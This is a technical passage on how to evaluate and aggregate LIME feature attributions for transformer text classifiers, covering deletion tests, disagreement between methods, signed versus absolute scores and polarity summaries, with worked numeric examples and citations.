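For most transformers nobody knows the true features, so researchers change the text and see how the classifier responds. Let $f(x)$ be the target probability of the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the top words of the explanation. The two most common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

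where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top words and $f(r)$ is the output when only those words remain. As Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, explain, a large comprehensiveness suggests that the words mattered, and a small sufficiency suggests that they were enough to support the prediction. Two of the earlier examples show how the measures can mislead:

| Text | Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
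|---|---|---|---|
| toy review, "dull" and "superb" | superb | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| long review, "food" or both "about" and "everything" | food | 0 | 0 |

In the toy review, sufficiency is negative because keeping only "superb" removes "dull", which raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95. In the second review, the words are redundant, so comprehensiveness is 0 and a correct explanation looks like a failed one.

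Papers usually average these measures over several list lengths, but the details vary, so the figures are only comparable within one paper. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Removing 0% changes nothing, and the formula divides the sum of the four results by five, so comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.6. The figures also depend on whether the researchers rank words by signed or absolute score.

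Deletion tests share LIME's problem with broken text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) raises the more basic objection that a deletion test is itself an explanation method. When only one word is removed, comprehensiveness is that word's single-deletion effect. Testing LIME against a deletion test therefore measures how well two explanation methods agree.

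To show the consequences, they tested three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg averages over replacements that BERT suggests, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding tokens. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Test deletes the top words | Test replaces the top words using BERT | Test pads the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
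| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method won the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to rank methods at all.

Deletion tests are useful for checking LIME's explanations, although rankings based on them call for caution. If LIME gives a word a high score and deleting that word sharply lowers the predicted probability, the user has learned that the classifier's output for that text depends on the word. However, these tests should favour LIME, because LIME fits its scores to texts with words deleted. A good result on a test that uses fluent replacements instead would be stronger evidence.

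### Comparing explanations with human judgement

Another common test measures plausibility by comparing an explanation's top words with the words that people marked as the reason for the label. The newsgroup explanation would score very poorly on this test because no annotator would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism, but it showed what the classifier had learned.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about text passages. They trained a BERT model that answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still chose the same answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers might give the question little weight, even though a person would consider it essential.

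People also disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 in HateXplain and 0.62 in a Portuguese dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also trained several BERT classifiers on HateXplain and used attention weights as explanations. One classifier's explanations matched the human marks best, with an overlap score of 0.557, but scored 0.380 on comprehensiveness, a deletion test. Another classifier had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.479, but an overlap of only 0.141. The explanations that best match human marks therefore don't always do best on deletion tests.

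A third kind of test rewords the text and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Ju and colleagues object that the classifier may process the new wording differently even if it predicts the same class. With two classes, matching predictions are weak evidence of the same process, because a random guess would match half the time. The reordering of LIME's top words under paraphrase, described earlier, may therefore partly reflect real changes in how the classifier processes the text.

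### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then defined several measures of agreement. Each takes the $k$ words with the largest absolute scores from both explanations:

- **Feature agreement** is the number of words that both lists contain, divided by $k$.
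- **Sign agreement** counts only the shared words that have the same sign in both lists.
- **Signed-rank agreement** counts only the shared words that have the same sign and the same position.

For example, take two made-up explanations with $k = 4$:

| Position | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb (+) | superb (+) |
| 2 | dull (−) | cast (+) |
| 3 | cast (−) | dull (−) |
| 4 | plot (+) | but (−) |

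The lists share three of their four words, so feature agreement is 0.75. The sign of "cast" differs, which leaves sign agreement at 0.50. Only "superb" has the same sign and position in both lists, so signed-rank agreement is 0.25.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to news articles from the AG News dataset, with $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Signed-rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank correlation over all the words was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others. (Kernel SHAP is a sampling version of SHAP.)

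The signed-rank figures understate how much the methods agree, because the measure is very strict. If one method puts an extra word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place, and signed-rank agreement is zero even though ten of the eleven words still match. Two lists of the same eleven words in unrelated orders would match in one position on average, a rank agreement of 0.09. A value below 0.1 therefore shows that the exact order is unreliable, but the methods may still have chosen many of the same words.

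Disagreement also doesn't show which method is wrong, and it's possible that neither is. The long review containing "not good" is an example. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which adds the words in random order and averages the change in output when a given word arrives. In half of all orders, "good" arrives before "not" and raises the probability by 0.4. In the other half it arrives after "not" and lowers it by 0.3, so its Shapley value is +0.05:

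| Method | Score of "good" |
|---|---|
| Single deletion | −0.30 |
| LIME, default kernel width | −0.04 |
| Shapley value | +0.05 |

All three numbers are correct for the same classifier and review. They differ because each method averages over a different set of incomplete texts. A user has to decide which texts matter before deciding which method to believe. In practice, people seem to choose more casually. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

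Explanation methods can agree more without explaining the classifier any better. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) reduced the disagreement between LIME and three other methods by splitting articles into segments and explaining each one separately. But a segment has fewer sentences to rank than a full article, so two methods are more likely to pick the same ones by chance. If two methods each pick three of five sentences at random, their picks overlap by 60% on average.

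### LIME against SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention

Recent comparisons on transformers put LIME somewhere in the middle. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, ran nine explanation methods through ten faithfulness tests. These are some of the results for a transformer trained on AG News:

| Method | Mean rank over ten tests | Deletion score (lower is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) |
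|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.7 | 0.163 | 0.028 |
| DeepFaith | 2.7 | 0.277 | 0.464 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.9 | 0.328 | 0.993 |
| LIME | 4.5 | 0.285 | −0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.9 | 0.545 | 0.015 |
| Feature ablation | 8.5 | 0.554 | 0.019 |

The deletion score measures how much of the prediction remains as the test removes words in order from the top of the list. The monotonicity correlation compares the total score of the removed words with the change in output, over a fixed series of removals. LIME ranked third of nine methods on the deletion score and last on the monotonicity correlation. On an LSTM trained on the same news data, LIME had a better mean rank than Kernel SHAP (4.6 against 6.4), so which of the two ranks higher depends on the model as well as the test.

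Some of the differences probably come from the set-up. Occlusion and feature ablation both hide parts of the input and record the change in output, so they should give similar results, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. DeepFaith, the paper's own method, is a neural network trained partly to do well on this kind of test. The paper also defines explanations as scores between 0 and 1, which leaves out their signs.

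LIME looks much worse in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used RoBERTa on HateXplain and its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa on BullySent, a set of posts mixing Hindi and English. "Overlap" is the share of words common to the explanation and the human marks, out of all the words in either. "Drop" is the fall in confidence when the top words are removed:

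| Method | HateXplain overlap | HateXplain drop | BullySent overlap | BullySent drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

On HateXplain, LIME has by far the smallest drop, but the comparison isn't fair. Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each method, pushing that method's explanations towards the human marks, so every row describes a different classifier. They gave LIME only 128 perturbed texts, which makes its scores about six times as noisy as they would be with the default of 5,000. They also limited LIME to fewer than ten words while allowing the other methods up to 25, and removing more words usually causes a larger drop. The scores that Mihaila and colleagues report for standard LIME aren't reliable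 evidence either, since they may come from explaining the wrong class.

The evidence against raw attention weights is more consistent. Eggen and colleagues compared several methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. SHAP and directly computed Shapley values did best, and methods that used attention alone did clearly worse. One method that combined attention with gradients came close to SHAP with much less computation. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026), SHAP also outperformed attention in word-removal tests on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, for film reviews and hate speech. Neither paper tested LIME, but it probably shares some of SHAP's advantage because both methods, like the tests, measure how the output changes when words are missing.

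Averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences between groups of texts. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested LIME and other methods on BERT, TinyBERT and RoBERTa, and found gaps in explanation quality between genders, some statistically significant in all five runs. A bias check that uses LIME should therefore test the explanations separately for each group.

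## When should scores stay signed, and when should absolute values be used?

A word's signed score shows whether it pushes the classifier toward or away from the target class, while its absolute score shows only how strongly it moves the output in either direction. Ranking words by signed score can give a sharply different order from ranking them by absolute score, so a test designed for one ranking can make accurate scores look worthless when applied to the other.

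### LIME ranks by size and reports direction

By default, the LIME package chooses and sorts words by the absolute value of their scores but keeps the signs, so the top word in the list may be one that counted against the prediction.

Suppose a made-up classifier starts from a target probability of 0.48 and adds a fixed amount for each of five words. A review containing all five gets 0.60. The amounts don't depend on the other words, so the LIME scores match them:

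| Word | LIME score | Position in signed order | Position in absolute order |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| dull | −0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| warm | +0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| slow | −0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| cast | +0.02 | 3 | 5 |

LIME ranks words by absolute score, so "dull" comes second in its list even though its negative score puts it last in the signed order. Anyone who wants the two strongest reasons for a positive prediction should score all the words, drop the negative ones and then keep the top two. Cutting the list to two words first would leave only "superb", because "dull" would take the other place and then be dropped.

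For images, the LIME package's display function shows only regions with positive scores by default. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested this because the positive regions give a sense of why the model might predict a class. The text explainer has no such filter, so people who move from images to text can easily misread its list of words.

### The order of removal changes a deletion test

Removing the words of the five-word review in the two orders gives these target probabilities:

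| Words removed | Signed order | Absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

After two removals, the target probability has fallen by 0.40 in the signed order but by only 0.05 in the absolute order, where removing "dull" cancels most of the effect of removing "superb". The scores are exactly right in both columns, but a drop in the target probability is the wrong measure for an absolute ranking. A better measure is the sum of the sizes of the successive changes, which is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 for the absolute order and 0.40 for the signed one.

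*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) is a benchmark for explanations of models that use tabular data. For classification, it explains the class with the highest predicted probability and keeps the scores signed. Sithakoul et al. considered adding up absolute scores over all the classes, but rejected the idea because the sign matters in classification.

For regression, where a model predicts a number such as the price of a diamond, they use absolute values because there is no target class. Positive and negative contributions both help bring the prediction to its final value, so a large negative one can matter as much as a large positive one. They also measure the size of the change in the prediction and ignore its direction.

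On a dataset of diamonds, removing features in order of absolute score changed the prediction a lot at first, then progressively less. Removing them in order of signed score changed it noticeably at the start, hardly at all in the middle, and noticeably again at the end, when the most negative features were removed. Signed order should produce this pattern when the measure ignores the direction of change, so the pattern isn't evidence that the signs were wrong. Someone who asks why a particular diamond is so expensive still needs the signs.

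In an experiment on images, signed scores came out ahead or behind depending on how the classifier had been trained. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, masked the pixels of food photographs from most to least important, then from least to most important, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. Their measure of fidelity is the area between the two curves. These are the results for Integrated Gradients:

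| Training | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 11.6 | 22.6 |
| with masked images added | 67.7 | 29.4 |

When the least important pixels are masked first, the signed order starts with the strongest evidence against the class, so the logit should rise. It did in the classifier trained on masked images, but in the ordinary classifier it fell immediately. Brocki and Chung suspect that the masking itself disturbed the model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare BERT for missing words either, so a deletion test on text could fail to confirm correct negative scores for the same reason. However, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, signed scores did better than absolute scores even after ordinary training, by 30.3 to 23.7.

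Signed scores have an advantage partly because they contain extra information, as Brocki and Chung say, and partly because the measure favours them by design. In the five-word review, where both rankings are exactly right, the average gap between the two curves is 0.50 for the signed order and 0.14 for the absolute one.

### Why words with negative scores still carry information

Some researchers retrain the classifier after removing the top features, so that it adapts to incomplete inputs. If accuracy stays high, they take this as a sign that the explanation missed the important features. Cai and colleagues show that this inference fails when the ranking is signed.

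They explained three image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). The original accuracies were 99.0%, 94.4% and 80.9%. They then removed 90% of the pixels and measured accuracy again, either after retraining the whole model or after adjusting only its last layer. These are the accuracies for Integrated Gradients, in percent:

| Pixels removed | What they retrained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
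|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | whole model | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| highest signed scores | whole model | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| all except the highest signed scores | whole model | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| random | last layer | 32.9 | 19.1 | 15.3 |
| largest absolute scores | last layer | 11.4 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| all except the highest signed scores | last layer | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.3 |

The top and bottom halves of the table aren't comparable, because adjusting only the last layer recovers much less accuracy.

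Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels gave better accuracy than keeping a random tenth on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so the explanations had found useful pixels. However, removing the pixels with the highest signed scores reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about as much on STL-10. Judged by removal alone, the explanations would look no better than chance.

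The results for absolute scores are mixed. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 11.35%, exactly the share of ones in the test set, so the model probably classified every image as a one. On CIFAR-10, removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores did no more damage than removing random pixels. Cai and colleagues give only one comparison for full retraining with absolute scores, beside an example image. Accuracy in that comparison was 6% lower than with random removal, and the lowest of the three orderings.

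The accuracy left after signed removal comes from features that two classes share. In a news dataset with 100 articles on each of four subjects, the word "chip" might occur in 60 technology articles, 20 business articles and no others. A quarter of the articles with "chip" are about business, the same share as in the whole dataset, so at first the word doesn't help decide whether an article is about business.

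Suppose we explain each article for its own class and delete the words with the highest signed scores. This removes "chip" from the technology articles, where its score is high and positive. The word stays in the business articles, where its score is negative because it pulls the prediction toward technology. Every remaining article with "chip" is then about business, so a retrained classifier can use the word as a perfect marker of that class. Deleting by absolute score would remove "chip" from both groups.

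With two classes, the same procedure can reverse which class the classifier associates with a word. If "slow" occurs in 60 negative reviews and 20 positive ones, the procedure leaves it only in the 20 positive ones, so the retrained classifier learns to treat "slow" as a sign of a positive review.

These experiments used gradient-based explanations of images, and the size of the effect may be very different for LIME on text. The outline of the masked pixels in a photograph can be enough to reveal the object, but deleted words leave no such outline. On the other hand, a single word such as "chip" can carry far more information than a single pixel.

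The share of the input removed also matters. Ten words are less than 5% of a 230-token film review, so a retrained classifier would mostly rely on words that LIME never listed, whatever their sign. The test also takes a lot of computation, because every training text must be explained. For 25,000 reviews at LIME's default setting, that is 125 million classifier runs, or about a week at 200 texts a second.

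### When positive and negative scores cancel

Suppose a word scores +0.30 in half of a set of texts and −0.30 in the other half. Its signed mean is 0, which makes the word look irrelevant. Its absolute mean is 0.30, the same as for a word that scores +0.30 in every text.

Reporting both the signed mean and the mean absolute score solves this. Dividing the absolute value of the signed mean by the mean absolute score gives a measure of consistency, which is 1 if the word's scores always have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely.

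Signed averages need the same target class for every text, because switching classes can make a word's scores cancel. Suppose "dull" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30 in every review. If LIME explains the predicted class each time, "dull" scores −0.30 in reviews predicted positive and +0.30 in those predicted negative. With equal numbers of each, the signed mean is zero, even though the word has the same effect in every review. With "positive" as the target class for every review, the mean is −0.30.

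If a word's positive and negative scores still cancel when the target class is fixed, the word's effect depends on the text, just as a preceding "not" changes the effect of "good". The next step is to read some texts where the word's score is positive and some where it is negative.

Most tools skip this check. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) note that the SHAP package and InterpretML, another explanation library, rank features by mean absolute score. All ten developers they interviewed used such rankings somewhere in their work. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also averages absolute local scores to get a global score.

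Okeson and colleagues compared this ranking with three others, using SHAP scores for a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. The first ranked features by the range of their signed scores, from lowest to highest, which would be 0.60 for the word that alternates between +0.30 and −0.30. The second used the range without the top and bottom 5% of scores. The third ranked features by how often they were among a person's top three by absolute score.

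The four rankings differed in useful ways. Capital gains had a mean absolute score of 0.73, against 0.43 for weekly working hours, yet capital gains were in the top three for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. When seven of the developers saw all four rankings, they became less sure of their first description of the model, as intended. They also worried about how long the comparison would take.

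### SP-LIME and the ranking of words across texts

Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME (submodular pick) to choose a few explanations that together give a person a fair picture of a classifier. It first gives each word $j$ a global importance based on its scores $w_{ij}$ in $n$ explanations, with 0 where a word doesn't appear:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_{ij}|}$$

It then looks for the set of texts whose explanations cover words with the highest total importance. Each word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set is intractable, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the text that increases the total most. The resulting set reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total.

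Dropping the signs makes sense when SP-LIME selects texts, because a person checking a classifier should see strong words of both signs, and the explanations themselves keep their signs. In one experiment, people were much better at choosing between two newsgroup classifiers when they saw texts chosen by SP-LIME rather than random ones. In another, people marking words for deletion removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random texts.

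SP-LIME's importance score works much less well for ranking words. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested it on a sentiment classifier and a newsgroup classifier, neither a transformer. They removed words from each text in order of global importance and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. SP-LIME's order was only slightly better than a random one, and the first words removed had no more effect than random words.

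The sum rewards frequency. A common word such as "the" can build up a large total from many tiny scores. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore tried dividing the sum of absolute scores by the number of explanations that include the word. They also tried keeping SP-LIME's importance but reducing it for words whose importance is spread over several classes:

$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

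Here $p_{cj}$ is the share of the word's importance that comes from texts assigned to class $c$, after taking the square root within each class and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The entropy $H_j$ is zero if all the importance comes from one class and largest if the importance is spread evenly across the classes.

Both alternatives clearly beat SP-LIME's ranking. The plain average did slightly better on sentiment, and the version with entropy did better on the 20 newsgroups. All three rankings use absolute scores, so the test's bias toward signed orders doesn't explain the differences between them, though it may have lowered all three results.

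The entropy doesn't restore the lost signs. Suppose "flawed" occurs mainly in favourable reviews ("flawed but brilliant") and always lowers the probability of "positive". Nearly all its absolute importance would come from texts assigned to the positive class, so the method would list "flawed" as a distinctive word for that class, even though the word counts against it.

Averaging also has a weakness. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that sums favour frequent, irrelevant words, while averages favour rare words that happened to matter once. They worked with Anchor, a method that marks a word if keeping it in place is enough to preserve the prediction in most altered copies of the text. Their solution compares how often a word is marked with how often it occurs unmarked:

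$$q_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a_j - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b_j$$

In this formula, $a_j$ is the word's share of all marked words, $b_j$ is its share of all unmarked words, and $\alpha$ is the assumed probability that a mark is correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a word like "the" that makes up 5% of the marked words and 6% of the unmarked ones gets 0.04. "Christmas", with 3% and 0.1%, gets 0.059, so it ranks above "the" despite having fewer marks.

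LIME scores can differ greatly in size between explanations of different texts. *NormLime* (2019) addresses this by weighting each absolute score by the feature's relative importance within the same explanation, then averaging over the explanations that include the feature.

### Noise makes absolute scores too large

If a word's limit score is zero and its score in a single run has a standard error of $s$, its average absolute score is

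$$\mathbb{E}\,|b| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

for normally distributed noise. This upward bias quickly disappears for words with a real effect:

| Limit score, in standard errors | Average absolute score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

With the standard error of 0.006 from the earlier example, an irrelevant word gets an average absolute score of 0.0048. That is harmless in one text, but SP-LIME adds up absolute scores across texts. Over 1,000 reviews, the scores for "the" would total 4.8 from noise alone. "Dreadful", with a score of −0.40 in each of ten reviews, would total 4.0 and rank below "the".

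Those figures assume that LIME scores every word. If a word needs an absolute score above 0.01 to enter the ten-word list, "the" appears in about one list in ten and its total falls to about 1.2, so noise inflates the sum less. But noise inflates the average more, because LIME lists the word only when the noise is large. The average over the lists that include "the" rises to 0.0125, more than twice the average over all the reviews.

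Unstable scores also distort comparisons. With 500 perturbed texts instead of 5,000, the same irrelevant word gets an average absolute score of 0.015. If someone explains one classifier with 500 perturbed texts and another with 5,000, the first will seem to rely more on unimportant words. Texts that the surrogate fits badly also have noisier scores, so they contribute more than they should to a global average.

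Two independent runs are enough to remove most of this bias. The analyst multiplies a word's signed scores from the two runs, averages the products over all the texts, and takes the square root, or zero if the average is negative. The noise in the two runs is independent, so it tends to cancel in the average, while a real effect contributes its square whatever its sign. For the word that alternates between +0.30 and −0.30, the result is 0.30. For "the" over 1,000 reviews, it is usually about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.0048 for the mean absolute score. Splitting the perturbed texts of a single run into two random halves and fitting a surrogate to each also works. This is somewhat noisier but needs no extra classifier runs.

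### When to take the absolute value

The right moment to drop the sign depends on whether the differences between the scores are real:

| Scores to combine | Why they differ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| fragments of one word | each is part of the word's effect | add them with their signs |
| repeated runs on one text | sampling noise | average them with their signs |
| the same word in different texts | partly real differences in its effect | report the signed and the absolute mean |

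Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into two fragments with scores of +0.30 and −0.10. According to the surrogate, removing the whole word lowers the target probability by 0.20, so the word's absolute score should be 0.20. Adding the fragments' absolute values gives 0.40, twice the surrogate's estimate. Adding absolute values also favours words with many fragments. If four fragments have no effect and their scores are independent noise with standard deviation $s$, their absolute values add up to $3.2s$ on average, while the absolute value of their sum averages $1.6s$.

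Averaging runs works the same way. For an irrelevant word with a standard error of 0.006, the mean of ten absolute scores is about 0.0048. The absolute value of the mean of ten signed scores is about 0.0015, and it shrinks further with more runs. Absolute values should therefore be taken after combining fragments and averaging runs, but before averaging over texts if the aim is to find words that matter in either direction.

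Brocki and Chung made a similar choice with the colour channels of each pixel. Their absolute scores add the absolute values of the three channels' scores, so a pixel still ranks as important even if its positive and negative scores would cancel. Their signed scores add the channels with their signs, which lets them cancel. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of losing the sign from the effect of taking absolute values before adding rather than after.

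Taking the absolute value can't undo cancellation within a single text. In the two-word review "not good", the word "good" has effects of +0.40 and −0.30, which nearly cancel and leave it with a score of +0.05. Its absolute score is also 0.05.

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, use a measure that avoids this cancellation. The total Sobol index of a word is the share of the variance in the classifier's output that involves the word, either alone or in combination with others:

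$$S_{T_j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all words except } j)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the variance in the output when word $j$ is added or removed and every other word is held fixed, averaged over the combinations of the other words. For "good", the variance is 0.04 without "not" and 0.0225 with it, which averages to 0.031. The total variance is 0.082, so the index is 0.38. If the index excluded the word's interactions with other words, it would be less than 0.01. The total index shows that "good" matters a great deal to this classifier, but the index has no sign.

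## What is lost when scores are reduced to positive and negative?

A polarity summary replaces signed LIME scores with the labels "positive" and "negative", which drops most of the information about how strongly each word affects the classifier. This does little harm in a display if the full scores are still available, but it causes mistakes when someone discards the scores and then counts, averages or compares the labels.

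### The forms a summary can take

The five-word review in the previous section had scores of +0.30 for "superb", −0.25 for "dull", +0.10 for "warm", −0.05 for "slow" and +0.02 for "cast". A polarity summary of it could take any of these forms:

| Form | Result for this review | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| label per word | superb, warm, cast: positive; dull, slow: negative | each word's direction | all sizes |
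| count or share | 3 positive, 2 negative (60% positive) | the balance of directions | sizes, and which words they were |
| two totals | +0.42 and −0.30 | the combined size on each side | which words contributed |
| two lists of top words | superb, warm; dull, slow | the strongest words on each side, in order | the gaps between them, and all other words |

Counts can also cover multiple texts, as in "this word is positive in 90% of reviews". The positive and negative totals preserve the most information about the prediction. Their sum is +0.12, the difference between this classifier's starting point of 0.48 and its output of 0.60.

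### Where labels work well

The LIME package's text display colours each word by the sign of its score and by default fades the colour of words with small scores, so it shows size as well as sign. For example, *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) shows a film review in which "clever" has a score of 0.36 towards the positive class and darker highlights mark more important words.

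The colours need a legend because they have no fixed meaning. That paper uses orange for class 0 and blue for class 1, while Mardaoui and Garreau use orange for a positive influence and blue for a negative one.

A label is also enough when the next step is a yes-or-no decision about each word. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system that rewrites offensive comments in software communities. LIME lists the five words that contribute most to the "offensive" classification, such as "stupid" (0.247) in "you and your stupid java answer". The system masks offensive words, and a language model suggests replacements. A score threshold drops polite words from LIME's list, and a separate pattern search catches offensive words that LIME missed.

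*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses LIME as a baseline for marking the unsafe words in a prompt. It runs LIME with 1,500 perturbed texts, keeps up to 25 words, and labels each word safe or unsafe by comparing its score with a threshold. It uses the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate development data, where F1 accounts for both missed words and false alarms. The best threshold isn't necessarily zero, so a word with a small positive score may still count as safe.

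Both systems keep the scores until the final step, so changing the threshold takes no new LIME runs.

Quick checks of a classifier don't need the exact sizes of the scores. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier labelled a negative text as positive, mainly because of the words "any" and "than". Seeing those two words listed as positive is enough to raise suspicion, and the paper suggests adding negative training examples that contain them.

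### Same counts, opposite predictions

Suppose a classifier starts from a target probability of 0.50 and adds a fixed amount for each word. Two four-word texts get these scores:

| | Scores | Count | Sum | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first text | +0.40, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 1 positive, 3 negative | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| second text | +0.05, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 | 1 positive, 3 negative | −0.40 | 0.10 |

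Both texts have the same counts, and the same labels if the words come in the same order. The classifier strongly favours the target class for the first text, even though treating the count as a vote would suggest a low probability for both.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) examines a review that BERT classified as positive. Most of the words have negative LIME scores, so counting the signs would suggest a negative prediction. The paper attributes the positive prediction to a strong interaction between "not" and "bad".

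Keeping the sizes of the scores doesn't always fix this. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text 0.8, "not" alone 0.2, "bad" alone 0.2 and "not bad" 0.7. With equal weights, LIME gives both words a score of −0.05, and the surrogate estimates 0.425 for the full text. Counting the signs and adding the scores both give a negative result, although the classifier gives the full text 0.7. A user who saw that the surrogate's R² is only 0.02 would know that the scores explain almost nothing, but a polarity summary doesn't include it.

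Signs also do not show the starting point, which is the classifier's output for a text with all its words removed. If that output is 0.90 and three words lower it by 0.05 each, every word is labeled negative, but the output for the full text is still 0.75.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found many cases of this kind with SHAP. They explained predictions for students whom a model, using a threshold of only 10%, had flagged as likely to fail. For a third of these students, the three features with the largest SHAP values all pushed towards passing.

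### A word that is "90% positive"

Shares across texts can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a word scores +0.01 in 90 texts and −0.50 in the other 10. It is positive in 90% of the texts, but its mean score is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.01 - 10 \times 0.50}{100} = -0.041$$

The share correctly measures how many texts have a higher target probability because of the word, but readers are likely to take it as showing whether the word raises that probability on average, which it doesn't measure.

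The result also depends on how many words each explanation includes. If LIME returns only ten words per text, a score of +0.01 may never be included, while a score of −0.50 almost certainly will be. A word whose scores are 90% positive could then be reported as 0% positive because of a display setting.

Rare words cause another problem, because a word that occurs in only one text, with a score of +0.001, counts as 100% positive. Mor and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in averages. Any table of shares should therefore give the number of texts beside each percentage.

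### Labels for words that do nothing

Noise reverses the sign of a limit score of half a standard error in about 31% of runs, and that of a score of two standard errors in about 2% (see the earlier table of wrong signs). These errors add up when positive and negative words are counted. The long review containing "not good" had 98 words with no effect, and noise makes about half of them positive. A typical run would label about 49 of the 100 words positive, give or take five. The review would look evenly balanced, although the only two words that matter both lower the probability.

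The share of texts in which a word gets a positive score depends on how many perturbed texts LIME uses for each explanation. Suppose a word has a limit score of +0.006 in every text, and the standard error is also 0.006. LIME gives the word a positive score in about 84% of the texts. With four times as many perturbed texts, the standard error halves and the share rises to 98%, even though the classifier and the word's expected score are unchanged.

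The lowest-ranked words in a list of top words have the same problem. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, keeping five features each time, only three features appeared consistently. A reader who saw only one list of five could not tell that the last two places were unreliable.

### Positive for which class?

The label "positive" is incomplete without a target class. In a two-class model, switching the target reverses every label. With more classes, the same word can be positive for some classes and negative for others.

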